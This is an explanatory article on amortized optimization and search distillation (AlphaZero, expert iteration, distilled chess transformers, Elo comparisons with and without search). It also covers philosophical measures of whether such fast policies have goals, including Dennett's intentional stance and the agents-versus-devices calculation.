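# Amortized optimization and whether fast policies distilled from search have goals

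## Search, trained policies and amortized optimization

Amortized optimization is a family of machine-learning methods for similar problems that recur. An ordinary optimizer solves each problem when it arrives. An amortized optimizer is a function, usually a neural network, trained beforehand on many such problems so that it can output an approximate solution straight away. The name comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it out. Here, the method spreads the computing time used for training over every later use.

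A program that works through possible futures and picks the one with the best score has a goal in a fairly plain sense, since the score is written in its code and determines what it does. It is much less clear whether a network trained to give the same answers is also goal-directed, because it has no such line of code and does not appear to compare futures.

An invented chess position illustrates the contrast. White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a rook on d1 and a queen on d2. Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, rooks on c8 and d8, and an undefended queen on b2. White, to move, wins by giving up the queen for the rook on d8. Black's only legal reply is to recapture with the other rook, and White's rook then takes on d8 with checkmate. Taking the black queen looks natural but loses at once, because White's queen leaves the d-file and Black's rook captures on d1 with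 checkmate.

A search program finds the right move by trying moves on an internal board. It captures on b2, runs through Black's replies, reaches the mate and marks that branch as lost. It does the same for the queen sacrifice, reaches a mate for White, and plays the sacrifice. A trained network takes the same position as input, applies a fixed series of arithmetic operations and outputs a number for every legal move. If the training went well, the sacrifice gets the largest number, even though no program outside the network has played out the recapture or the mate.

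Both systems have a policy, a rule that maps a situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. Search, also called online planning, means generating and comparing possible futures at the moment of decision. The value of a position is its expected result, given how both sides will play from there. A fast policy is a trained policy that picks its action in one or a few network passes, with no search program around it. The training objective is the quantity that training adjusts the network to improve, such as the number of games won.

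### The AlphaZero loop

The best-known method for turning search into a policy comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), a single network $f_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ takes a position $s$ and gives two outputs, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$. The policy head outputs $\mathbf{p}$, a probability for each move. The value head outputs $v$, an estimate of the final result, with a loss counted as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. Training starts from random parameters and repeats a loop.

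1. From the current position the program runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of continuations unevenly, with more effort where the moves look good. Each simulation walks down the tree. At every step it favours moves that few earlier simulations have tried, that the policy head rates as likely, and that have led to positions with high values on average.
2. The program counts how often the simulations chose each move in the starting position. The counts, divided by their total, form a probability distribution $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program draws its move from it. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends with a result $z$.
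3. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss
$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$
The leading term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The middle one pulls the move probabilities towards the visit counts, and the last keeps the parameters small.
4. The adjusted network guides the searches in the next games.

Suppose an untrained network evaluates the position above and assigns 60% probability to taking the queen and 2% to the sacrifice (these numbers are also invented). The early simulations mostly take the queen. Some of them find the mate on d1, which lowers the average value of the capture, so later simulations shift to other moves until a few try the sacrifice and find a win. If 720 of the 800 simulations end up choosing the sacrifice, its training target is 0.9, compared with the network's original 0.02. After enough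 similar examples, the policy head puts most of its probability on the sacrifice before any search. When a similar pattern then appears several moves deep in another search, the simulations go to the right move immediately, and the program can use the remaining ones to search deeper.

The result of the game, $z$, appears only in the value head's term of the loss. The policy head's term measures agreement with the search. Winning still affects the policy head indirectly, because the search scores finished games by the rules and relies on the value head elsewhere, and because the two heads share parameters. Strictly, though, the policy head's training objective is to reproduce what the search does, and winning is the objective of the loop as a whole.

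The loop also uses far more computation for search than for training. For their main runs, Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games by search and 64 processors of a newer type to train the networks. The chess run took nine hours and 44 million games. Removing the search after training and keeping the policy head leaves a fast policy that needs only one network evaluation per move, where the search needed hundreds. It is noticeably weaker than the full program but still plays well.

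AlphaZero is an example of expert iteration, a more general scheme named by Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A fast but weaker apprentice plays games against itself to produce positions, and a slow but strong expert, normally a tree search, chooses what to do in each one. A new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices and is then used in the search to make a better expert. AlphaGo Zero, the direct predecessor of AlphaZero, was an independent version of the same algorithm. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) places expert iteration within an older family of methods called approximate policy iteration, which alternate between improving a policy and fitting a function to the improvement. Expert iteration is new in that its improvement step looks several moves ahead, instead of one as in the textbook version.

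Using the apprentice to guide the expert's search can make the expert much stronger. In Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges, Anthony and colleagues added a trained policy network to a plain tree search. The guided search won 97% of its games against the unguided one, even though the network halved the speed of the search. Doubling the number of simulations in the plain search gave a win rate of only 56%. What the apprentice has learned from old searches can therefore improve a new search more than extra computing time does.

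The apprentice's strength also depends on what it copies. Anthony and colleagues trained one network on the single move that the search chose and another on the search's whole distribution of visits. The two networks failed to predict the search's favourite move about equally often (47.0% and 47.7% of the time), but the one trained on visits was about 50 Elo points stronger, which gives it an expected score of about 57% against the other on the usual rating scale. Visit counts carry information about which mistakes do little harm, because the search splits its visits between moves that are nearly equally good.

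### Amortization in general

Imitating a tree search is a special case of something that statisticians and engineers do in many fields. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, gives a common notation for it. Let $x$ be the context, $y$ a candidate solution and $f(y;x)$ the cost of that solution in that context. To solve each case separately is to compute

$$y^{\star}(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y;x)$$

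from scratch for every $x$ that comes along. In chess, $x$ would be the position, $y$ the move and $f$ the value of the move with its sign reversed. (Amos works with continuous solutions, so the fit is closer if $y$ is a vector of move probabilities.) The amortized version fits one function $\hat y_\theta$ over many cases:

$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\, f(\hat y_\theta(x);x),$$

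where $p(x)$ says how often each context occurs. In the separate version the minimisation runs over solutions to one problem. In the amortized version it runs over the parameters of a function that has to serve for all problems at once, and what counts is the average. A function can therefore do very well by this standard and still be poor in contexts that $p(x)$ makes rare.

If somebody already has good solutions, it is possible to train on those and leave $f$ out of the training too:

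$$\arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x)}\, \lVert y^{\star}(x)-\hat y_\theta(x)\rVert^2 .$$

This is distillation, which means training one system to reproduce the outputs of another that is stronger or slower. AlphaZero's policy head and the apprentice in expert iteration are both trained this way, with visit counts in place of the true solution and a different measure of distance. The method's weakness, as Amos points out, is that it counts two errors of the same size equally even if one is far worse under $f$. Choosing a target that reflects how much each error matters can recover some of the lost performance, and the 50 Elo points in Hex are a small example.

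Amos calls a model fully amortized if it maps the context to a solution without access to $f$. A semi-amortized model also uses $f$ when it runs, for instance by taking a few optimization steps from a learned starting point. The full AlphaZero program resembles a semi-amortized model, since its search starts from a learned guess and still scores finished games by the rules. The dispute about goals is about policies like AlphaZero's policy head, which is fully amortized when used alone. It isn't given the objective when it chooses a move, so whatever it has of the objective must already be in its weights.

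The word "amortized" entered this field through statistics. In *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013) asked how people can recognise words and scenes in a few hundred milliseconds when the probabilistic inference that seems to describe their perception takes so much computation. They answered that people and robots face many similar inference problems, so they can do part of the computation in advance and share it across problems. Their algorithm learns from samples how to guess hidden causes from observations, and a slower sampling procedure then accepts or rejects the guesses. AlphaZero divides the work between its network and its search in a rather similar way.

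Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people also save computation by reusing earlier inferences. They told 146 participants about a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe, and asked how likely particular officers were to defect. One question contained another as a sub-problem. Among participants who answered the smaller question first, answers to the two questions were modestly correlated (0.28). Among those who answered it afterwards, the correlation was not significant. A second experiment found that people also answered the larger question faster when the smaller one came first. Amortization here means storing an answer and reusing it. This is weaker than fitting a function, because a stored answer helps only when the same sub-problem recurs, while a fitted function also gives an output for positions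 that nobody has solved.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, had been using amortized optimization for years under other names. Amos notes that they almost always use a learned policy for control problems because the policy often has to run quickly. His tutorial brings their methods and those of statisticians under one definition.

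### Direct and amortized optimization

In 2022 Beren Millidge brought the term into discussions of AI safety by contrasting direct and amortized optimization. A direct optimizer searches anew in each situation for the action that scores best, while an amortized optimizer evaluates a function it learned earlier. *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, a reader's summary of the idea, treats the two as ends of a spectrum, with humans and programs like AlphaGo somewhere in between. According to the summary, with unlimited computing power a direct optimizer would approach the best action under its objective, while an amortized one would approach the best description of its training data.

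The claim about limits applies better to a fixed dataset than to AlphaZero. In expert iteration, the network strengthens the search that generates its training data, so more compute improves both the data and the network's fit to them. The policy head can therefore surpass the early searches it was trained on.

Millidge's formulas, written for Bayesian inference, need some repair. As first published, both had an argmax in front of a quantity that measures error, and readers pointed out that one wants to make an error small. The formula for direct optimization used the letter $\theta$ both for the unknown quantity and for the thing being chosen. The one for amortized optimization had $\theta$ on its left-hand side, although what training adjusts is $\phi$, the weights of the network. With separate letters and the right sign, the pair becomes

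$$\lambda^{\star} = \arg\min_{\lambda} \mathrm{KL}\big[q_\lambda(\theta)\,\Vert\, p(\theta\mid x)\big], \qquad \phi^{\star} = \arg\min_{\phi} \mathbb{E}_{(x,\theta^\star)\sim D}\, \mathcal{L}\big(\theta^{\star}, f_\phi(x)\big).$$

Here $q_\lambda$ is an approximate distribution over the unknown $\theta$, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another), $D$ is a set of cases with their solutions, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the error on a single case. One reader also objected that Millidge had compared $q$ with the joint distribution $p(x,\theta)$ rather than with $p(\theta\mid x)$. This does not change the solution, because for a fixed $x$ the two versions differ only by a constant, so the same $q$ minimizes both. The corrected formulas are Amos's separate problem and his regression problem in different notation.

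A more serious doubt is that a learner could pick up a direct optimization algorithm from data, as one commenter observed under *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*. If so, "amortized" describes how people build and run a system, and leaves open what happens inside it. Millidge thought that current networks have little room for powerful internal search, and expected amortized systems to stay close to past behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Both claims are empirical and don't follow from the definitions.

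### When the training pays for itself

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, give enough figures to estimate roughly how many decisions it takes before amortizing takes less compute than searching. They took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, evaluate every legal move in about 530 million positions, at 50 milliseconds a move, which produced 15.3 billion labels. They then trained networks to predict the labels and used them as a policy that plays the legal move with the highest prediction.

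The labels took 15.3 billion × 0.05 seconds, or 765 million seconds, which is about 24 years on a single machine. Searching a position during play, with the same 50 milliseconds for each of about 30 legal moves, takes about 1.5 seconds. The search time saved therefore exceeds the time spent on labels after 510 million moves (765 million / 1.5), roughly the number both players together make in ten million games.

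This break-even point is expected, because labelling a position takes the same work as searching it once. Training on searched positions therefore starts to save search time once the policy has played about as many moves as there were positions in its training set. The small gap between the break-even point (510 million) and the number of positions labelled (530 million) comes from rounding the number of legal moves.

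This still leaves out the network's own costs. If $L$ is the cost of the labels, $T$ that of training, $s$ that of one search and $n$ that of one decision by the network, the break-even number is

$$N = \frac{L+T}{s-n},$$

and the sum above sets $T$ and $n$ to zero. Neither is zero. Ruoss and colleagues trained for 10 million steps on batches of 4,096 examples, and their policy runs the network once for every legal move, so about 30 times per decision. Both costs push $N$ up, and if $n$ ever reached $s$ there would be nothing to recover. The policy also plays somewhat worse than the 1.5-second search, so the seconds saved are not quite seconds of the same thing. In the other direction, one set of labels can train any number of networks, and a trained network costs almost nothing to copy.

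Amortization doesn't require solving the training problems first when training can use $f$ directly. Amos gives the example of a network that finds compact codes for images. It took 0.4 milliseconds for a batch of 1,024 images, while solving the same problems from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. Chess is a hard case because good labels there come from long searches.

Some policies amortize learning as well as the choice of a move. A meta-learned policy is trained over many tasks and adapts to a new one through its memory, while its weights stay fixed. For example, a network trained in thousands of mazes, each with the reward in a different place, might wander at first in a new maze, find the reward, and then walk straight to it on every later attempt. The term "meta-learning" also covers methods, prominent in Amos's tutorial, that learn a good starting point and then adjust it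 by gradient steps for each new task, but the policies meant here take no such steps. They are an awkward case for the view that fast policies are bundles of fixed reflexes, because from the outside they appear to find out what to aim for.

The computing happens early in all these systems, which raises two questions. The first is about measurement. Some proposals for detecting goals use description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that produces a given behaviour. They treat a system as goal-directed if "it does what best achieves G" is an economical description of what it does. Some versions add a penalty for the computing time the description needs. "It plays the move that a long search for a win would find" is short, but a long search takes a lot of time, and a fast policy takes very little. A measure with a time penalty may therefore classify the search program as having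 a goal but not a network that plays the same moves, even though the main difference between them is whether the computing happened before the game or during it. Would it be a mistake to conclude that the network has no goal?

The other question is whether the goal belongs to the network or to the process that trained it. A person who copies a strong player's moves need not want to win, and a printed table of those moves has no goals. If a fast policy is like the table, then the goal of winning belonged to the training loop, with its millions of searches, and the network is only the loop's product.

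## How much strength survives without search

The dispute over whether fast policies have goals depends on the premise that such a policy plays almost as well as the search used to train it. If it played far worse, a measure on which it lacks the goal of winning could be right simply because the policy often fails to find winning moves. Researchers can test the premise directly in game programs by switching off the search and letting the same network play alone.

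Researchers usually report the results as Elo ratings. If one player's rating is $d$ points above another's, its expected score per game, with a draw worth half a point, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

An Elo lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 76%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 700 gives 98%. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and ratings from different groups of players may not be comparable.

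### Chess with the search switched off

Ruoss and colleagues ran a tournament between their distilled networks and several chess engines, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method. Each pair played 400 games. The researchers also gave each player 10,000 puzzles from Lichess and counted a puzzle as solved only if the player got every move right.

| Player | Search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
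|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy head | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value head | one move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, full program | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy head | none | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value head | one move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, full program | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Distilled network, 270 million parameters | none | 2299 | 95.4% |
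| Stockfish 16, the network's teacher | 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16 | 1.5 seconds per position | 2935 | 100.0% |

None of the three policies comes close in match results to the search it learned from. Without search, AlphaZero's Elo rating falls by 693 points and Leela's by 566, so the full programs should score about 98% and 96% against their own policy heads. The distilled network is rated 412 points below its teacher, which should score about 91% against it.

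To play with the value head alone, the program makes each legal move on an internal board, evaluates the resulting position and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This is a search one move deep. It takes about 30 network passes and recovers 215 of the 693 points AlphaZero lost and 126 of Leela's 566. The distilled network also needs about 30 passes, but it takes the position and a candidate move as input, so no program has to compute the resulting position.

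Comparisons between different programs are less reliable than comparisons of one program with and without search. AlphaZero's networks have only 27.6 million parameters, the engines receive the whole game as input while the distilled network receives little more than the current position, and the training methods differ. Even a perfect copy of the labels from the teacher, Stockfish, would fall well short of what Stockfish can do, because Stockfish gains 224 points when it spends the same total time on one search of the position instead of a separate search for every move.

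Larger networks came closer to the teacher's strength, with tournament ratings rising from 2025 at 9 million parameters to 2259 at 136 million and 2299 at 270 million. Roughly doubling the parameters in the last step added 40 points. At that rate, closing the remaining gap would take about ten more doublings, or a thousand times as many parameters, and the rate might not hold. Ruoss and colleagues leave open whether more scale would be enough.

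### Why the same network has two ratings

Playing blitz on Lichess, the 270-million-parameter network reached 2895 against humans but 2299 against other programs. (The tournament figure is also 2299 because Ruoss and colleagues fixed the tournament's scale to that rating.) Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between the two Lichess ratings. People tend to resign lost positions while programs play on, which hurts a network that has trouble finishing won games. Humans and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, so their rating scales may have diverged. Programs may also punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do.

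Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. The first two would mean that the 2895 rating overstates the network's strength. The third means that some of its mistakes matter little until it meets an opponent who searches. Stockfish also helped a little in the Lichess games, because it could choose among the network's top moves once the position was overwhelmingly won.

In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) call networks of this kind "master" strength rather than "grandmaster", citing the 600-point difference. The "grandmaster" label rests on results from online blitz and engine tournaments. Online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings for players of equal strength, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, where each side has hours to think. The only reported games outside online blitz and engine tournaments are five exhibition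 games against a player rated 2100.

Even the lower label means strong play for a system without search, and memorization can't explain it. The network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions occur in its training data, so at least 94% of the puzzles were both new to it and solved. Positions from ordinary games overlap more with the training data (14.7%), but mostly in the opening, and virtually every game soon reaches positions that aren't in the data.

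The network is also too small to memorize all its training labels separately. Each of the 15.3 billion labels is one of 128 grades and takes up to 7 bits to store, so together they take up to about 107 billion bits. At 32 bits each, the network's 270 million parameters hold fewer than 9 billion bits. The network can fit so many labels only by using regularities among them, and those regularities also apply to new positions. This doesn't establish that the network looks ahead, because good pattern recognition would also work on new positions.

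### Go, Hex and Atari

The gap is much wider in Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017), the AlphaGo Zero paper, reports a tournament in which the raw network always played its most probable move. The raw network reached an Elo rating of 3,055, while the same network with five seconds of search per move reached 5,185. The Elo formula would give it about one win in 200,000 games against the version with search, but that estimate is unreliable across so large a gap.

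However, the raw network was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion in 2015. One pass through a fast policy can therefore be nearly as strong as a large search with earlier networks, but still far weaker than a search that uses the policy itself.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts KataGo, a strong open-source Go program, at about 2738 on the goratings.org scale when it plays without search, which is the level of a weak professional. Eight simulations per move add roughly 325 points to that rating, and 512 add 1,762, which takes the program more than 600 points above the best human. Between those two settings, each doubling of the search adds about 240 points. The estimates assume that gains measured between versions of KataGo would carry over to games against people.

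Several search algorithms give this advantage. In Hex, *Policy Gradient Search* compared raw networks with four search methods, each given 800 iterations per move. All four clearly beat the raw networks, and the better methods differed from each other by only about 20 to 65 points on average.

How much search helps depends on the game. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns its own model of a game without access to the rules and searches in that model. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) varied the amount of search given to trained networks. In Go, strength kept rising with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. Across 57 Atari video games, the average score rose only slightly and levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy did well with no search. In a closer comparison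 using Ms. Pacman, a maze game, search helped throughout training, but far less than in Go.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari policy has internalised the benefits of search. They also suggest that the learned model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, which would limit what any search using it could achieve. Either explanation could account for a small gap between the policy and its search, but matching the search shows that a policy is good only if the search itself is good. Without an independent standard of good play, a small gap is therefore weak evidence that the policy is near-optimal.

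### Trading search for training

Small Hex boards have such a standard because the program MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated them on a scale where perfect play is zero. The best agents played about evenly with MoHex. Reaching near-perfect play on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one graphics card.

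Those agents still used a small search of 64 positions per move. Jones then varied its size, from 512 positions down to one, where only the raw network is left. For a fixed playing strength, ten times as much training compute replaced about fifteen times as much compute during play, or

$$C_{\text{play}} \propto C_{\text{train}}^{-1.18},$$

where the exponent is the logarithm of 15 to base 10. To match an agent that searches 512 positions with a network of the same size that searches only one, this rule requires about 200 times the training ($200^{1.18} \approx 512$).

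Jones had expected compute to be much more effective during play than during training, and was surprised that training could replace it so easily. His explanation is that a search optimizes for one position, while training has to optimize for the whole range of positions. This matches Amos's distinction between separate and amortized problems.

In principle, then, enough training can make up for the strength a policy loses without search, but the compute required rises steeply with the size of the problem. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute for perfect play by seven, so a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much as a 9×9 board if the trend continued that far. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but the estimate of how much training can replace a given amount of search comes only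 from Hex.

This is compatible with a more pessimistic reading of the Go results. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) suggests that the 2,000-point gap in AlphaGo Zero may mean better policy networks can't easily replace search. In Hex, ten times the compute added about 500 points. If the same rate held in Go, which nobody has shown, gaining 2,130 points would take more than ten thousand times the compute. Replacing search may well be possible in Go and still require far too much compute.

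### Training a policy to play alone

Some of the loss in strength might come from how these policies learn. Miłosz and colleagues argue that training a policy to imitate search prepares it poorly for playing without search.

Part of the weakness without search comes from the training target. Visit counts describe what a searching player should do, which can differ from the best choice for a player who won't search on the next move either. Suppose a queen sacrifice wins only if four precise moves follow. A program with search can rely on finding them, but a policy head that misses the third has lost its queen and might have done better with a quiet move.

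Visit counts are also a crude summary of a search. In *Combining Q-Learning and Search with Amortized Value Estimates*, Hamrick, Bapst and colleagues (2019) built a toy task with a chain of 11 states and 100 actions in each, most of which could end the attempt at once. A small search makes many of its visits to bad actions, and a policy trained on the counts learns to favour them. An agent trained on the search's value estimates instead did much better with small search budgets. Both methods worked with large budgets, so this defect matters less for programs that run hundreds of simulations per move.

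The other mismatch is between the positions the policy sees in training and those it reaches in play. The training games come from players that use search and rarely make certain mistakes. A policy playing without search does make them, and then has to continue from positions that were rare in its training.

To correct both, Miłosz and colleagues took the strongest released network of this type, Leela's Chessformer, and trained it further on games against itself, with one network evaluation per position and no search. They rewarded the network based on the result of the game and penalized it for dropping moves that the original version had rated as promising. Without such a penalty, the policy put 99.9% of its probability on a single opening line.

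After 2,000 training steps, the best version had gained 16.6 ± 8.3 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the original, it won 361, drew 318 and lost 321. The authors acknowledge that luck probably accounts for some of the gain, since this was the best of many configurations. On 100,000 puzzles, the main versions with the penalty scored between 94.7% and 94.9%, up from 93.9%.

Most of the improvement came in positions where the original network had nearly chosen the right move. In 71% of the positions where it chose wrongly, the right move was its second choice, and further training often made that move its first choice. Training never did this for a move to which the original network had given a probability below 5%.

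A gain of 17 points is small compared with the hundreds that search adds. The experiment was short and deliberately kept the network close to where it started, so longer training might achieve more. Still, the experiment provides no evidence that a badly chosen training target explains most of the gap.

A control network in the same study learned only from puzzle solutions, for the same number of steps. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose to 96.8%, the best in the study, but it lost 258 Elo points and scored about 22% against the original network. Miłosz and colleagues attribute the loss to the fixed set of training positions, which differ from those the policy reaches in its own games. A plausible mechanism is that every puzzle contains a winning tactic and most positions in a game don't, so a network trained on puzzles alone may attack when it should wait. Similar puzzle scores in the table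 above therefore don't imply similar strength in games. The distilled network almost equals AlphaZero with search on puzzles (95.4% and 95.6%) but is 171 Elo points weaker in games.

### Language models that answer at once

A language model that answers without writing out its reasoning is like a chess network without search. Written reasoning lets the model work through alternatives before it settles on an answer. Without it, the model produces each token of the answer in a single pass.

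Ruoss and colleagues tested one such case, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, by giving it the record of a game and having it write the next move. It solved 66.5% of the puzzles, more than AlphaZero's policy head, and reached a rating of 1755 against programs on Lichess. It was trained mainly to predict text, and no search supplied targets for its moves. Whatever it had learned about good moves came from the written records of people who had done the thinking.

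The model dates from 2023, and its result doesn't establish the limits of later models. It does show that a policy can learn a fair amount of chess from the products of people's deliberation, even if nobody set out to distil a search.

### How near is near-optimal

A policy can choose well in almost every position and still lose nearly every match against a search program. Suppose it makes a losing mistake on 2% of its moves. Its chance of playing a 40-move game without one is $0.98^{40}$, or about 45%, so an opponent who always exploits these mistakes would win more than half the games. Training to reduce average error can leave such rare mistakes uncorrected.

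A single pass also tends to go wrong where the right move depends on a long forced sequence, which is where search is most useful. Miłosz and colleagues tested the original Chessformer on positions with a forced checkmate, and required the right move at every step. It solved 99.9% of the mates in one, 98.8% of those in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer mates offer more chances to go wrong, but their first moves also seem harder to find. If the mate in four that remains after the first move of a mate in five is about as hard as the other mates in four, the network finds that first move only about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2). The same calculation gives 94% for a mate in three.

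"Near-optimal" therefore fairly describes the typical move in chess, and perhaps play in many Atari games, but not whole games of chess or Go against an opponent with search. The question about goals doesn't depend on near-optimal play, since a policy of master strength already chooses winning moves far too often for chance or memory to explain. But such a policy doesn't always play the move that wins, and many of the exceptions will be in positions where winning takes a long calculation.

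## Reading goals off behaviour

A person playing against one of these fast policies can predict most of its moves by assuming that it wants to win. On one philosophical view, having a goal is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way, however the system computes its actions.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave this view its best-known form. *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses its material make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer uses what it is built to do, as when someone looks at an alarm clock and knows when it will ring. In the intentional stance, the observer treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do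 whatever best serves those wants.

Dennett gives the example of a chess computer that declines to take a knight because it would later lose a rook. The intentional stance often leaves several possible moves, but far fewer than the rules allow. Dennett reckons that perhaps half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit. In the position with the queen sacrifice, the stance leaves only one. Anyone who assumes that White wants to win and sees the mate on d8 expects the queen to take the rook. This prediction is right for both the search program and the trained network, and it takes far less work than doing the network's arithmetic by hand.

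Dennett attributes goals only where doing so helps with prediction. Someone could say that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett argues that this adds nothing, because everybody already knew the lectern would stay put, and the speaker chose its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, animals and computers, however, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do.

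But then having a goal might depend on how clever the observer is. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle would not need the intentional stance to predict people either. Dennett replies that they would still miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different finger movements and tones of voice, all with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of beliefs and wants groups these together. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he compares beliefs and wants to centres of gravity, which are real because they are good abstractions, even though nobody finds one by taking an object apart. On this account, a pattern is real if it supports predictions from a description much shorter than a full record of the details.

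Dennett separates the claim that behaviour shows such a pattern from the claim that a similar pattern inside the brain produces it. He thinks some version of the second claim will prove correct for people, but it is an empirical hypothesis, and the behavioural pattern would be just as real if it turned out to be false. On his view, a fast policy could therefore want to win even if it had no stored goal or internal search.

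He still thinks a system's internal organisation matters. A thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank just as well as the heat in a room, so it hardly has beliefs about heat. A system with many ways of sensing and acting needs a far more specific internal organisation to behave sensibly, and the complexity of that organisation can grow explosively with each new ability. A printed table of chess moves is therefore a less troubling counterexample. A table that covered every position would pass the behavioural test, but nobody could build one. The distilled chess network is too small even to store its own training labels.

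### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. An observer records a system's inputs $x$ and its actions $y$ and considers two kinds of explanation. A device is a direct rule from inputs to actions. An agent is a utility function, which scores outcomes, together with the assumption that the system mostly acts to get a high score. Let $M_d(y\mid x)$ be the average probability that the devices under consideration give to the observed actions, and $M_g(y\mid x)$ the average for the agents. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

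$$P(\text{agent}\mid x,y)=\frac{M_g(y\mid x)}{M_g(y\mid x)+M_d(y\mid x)}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a gridworld, a small grid of squares, with four coloured balloons. Their devices choose each move using only the kind of square straight ahead and the direction of the last move. Their agents take a shortest route to one of the balloons but make a wrong move with probability $\varepsilon$. The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$ and averages over all values from 0 to 1.

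In a maze invented for illustration, a corridor runs two squares right, two up, two right, two up and two right, ending at a magenta balloon. At each of the four bends, a side passage continues straight ahead, and one of the other three balloons lies some way down each of the first three passages. A system enters moving right and takes the shortest route to the magenta balloon, which is ten steps. Every square on the way has exactly one best move for reaching that balloon.

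An agent heading for the magenta balloon makes ten correct moves with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^{10}$, which averages to

$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^{10}\,d\varepsilon=\frac{1}{11}.$$

Each balloon has a prior probability of 1/4, so this goal contributes 1/44. The other goals add almost nothing, because the system walks past the turning to each of those balloons.

The device explanation has to learn a separate habit for each combination of view and last move. It gives an action the probability $(n_a+1)/(n+4)$, where $n$ is the number of times that combination has occurred and $n_a$ the number of times the system then took that action. With an empty square ahead and a last move to the right, the system goes right, right, up, right, up, which has the probability

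$$\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac25\cdot\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac37\cdot\tfrac28=\tfrac{1}{560}.$$

After a move up, it goes up, right, up, right, with probability 1/210. The last step, with the balloon straight ahead, has probability 1/4. The product is 1/470,400, so the odds are about 10,700 to 1 that the system is an agent. The goal explains why the system turns at a bend but not on a straight stretch. The device explanation does badly because the view is the same in both places.

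In one of the paper's own trajectories, a system that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device, at odds of over 200 million to 1. Another system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away but was still classified as an agent, at nearly 100,000 to 1, because the balloon was so hard to reach. The result also depends on which goals the observer allows. A system that set off for one balloon and then turned to another was classified as an agent only if the observer allowed for changes of goal.

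One of Orseau and colleagues' examples is a fast policy, AlphaGo's policy network, which plays Go at a high level without tree search. They regard it as entirely reactive, but think there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance towards it, because a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, while the goal of winning at Go is very simple to express. They didn't calculate the odds, which would require knowing the best moves in every position the network had faced.

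### Scoring a utility function

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they measure how strongly a system's actions point to a goal. For a given utility function $U$, they construct a range of model players from completely random to perfect. If there is only one decision to make, a model player in situation $s$ picks action $a$ with probability

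$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,s])}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a',s])}.$$

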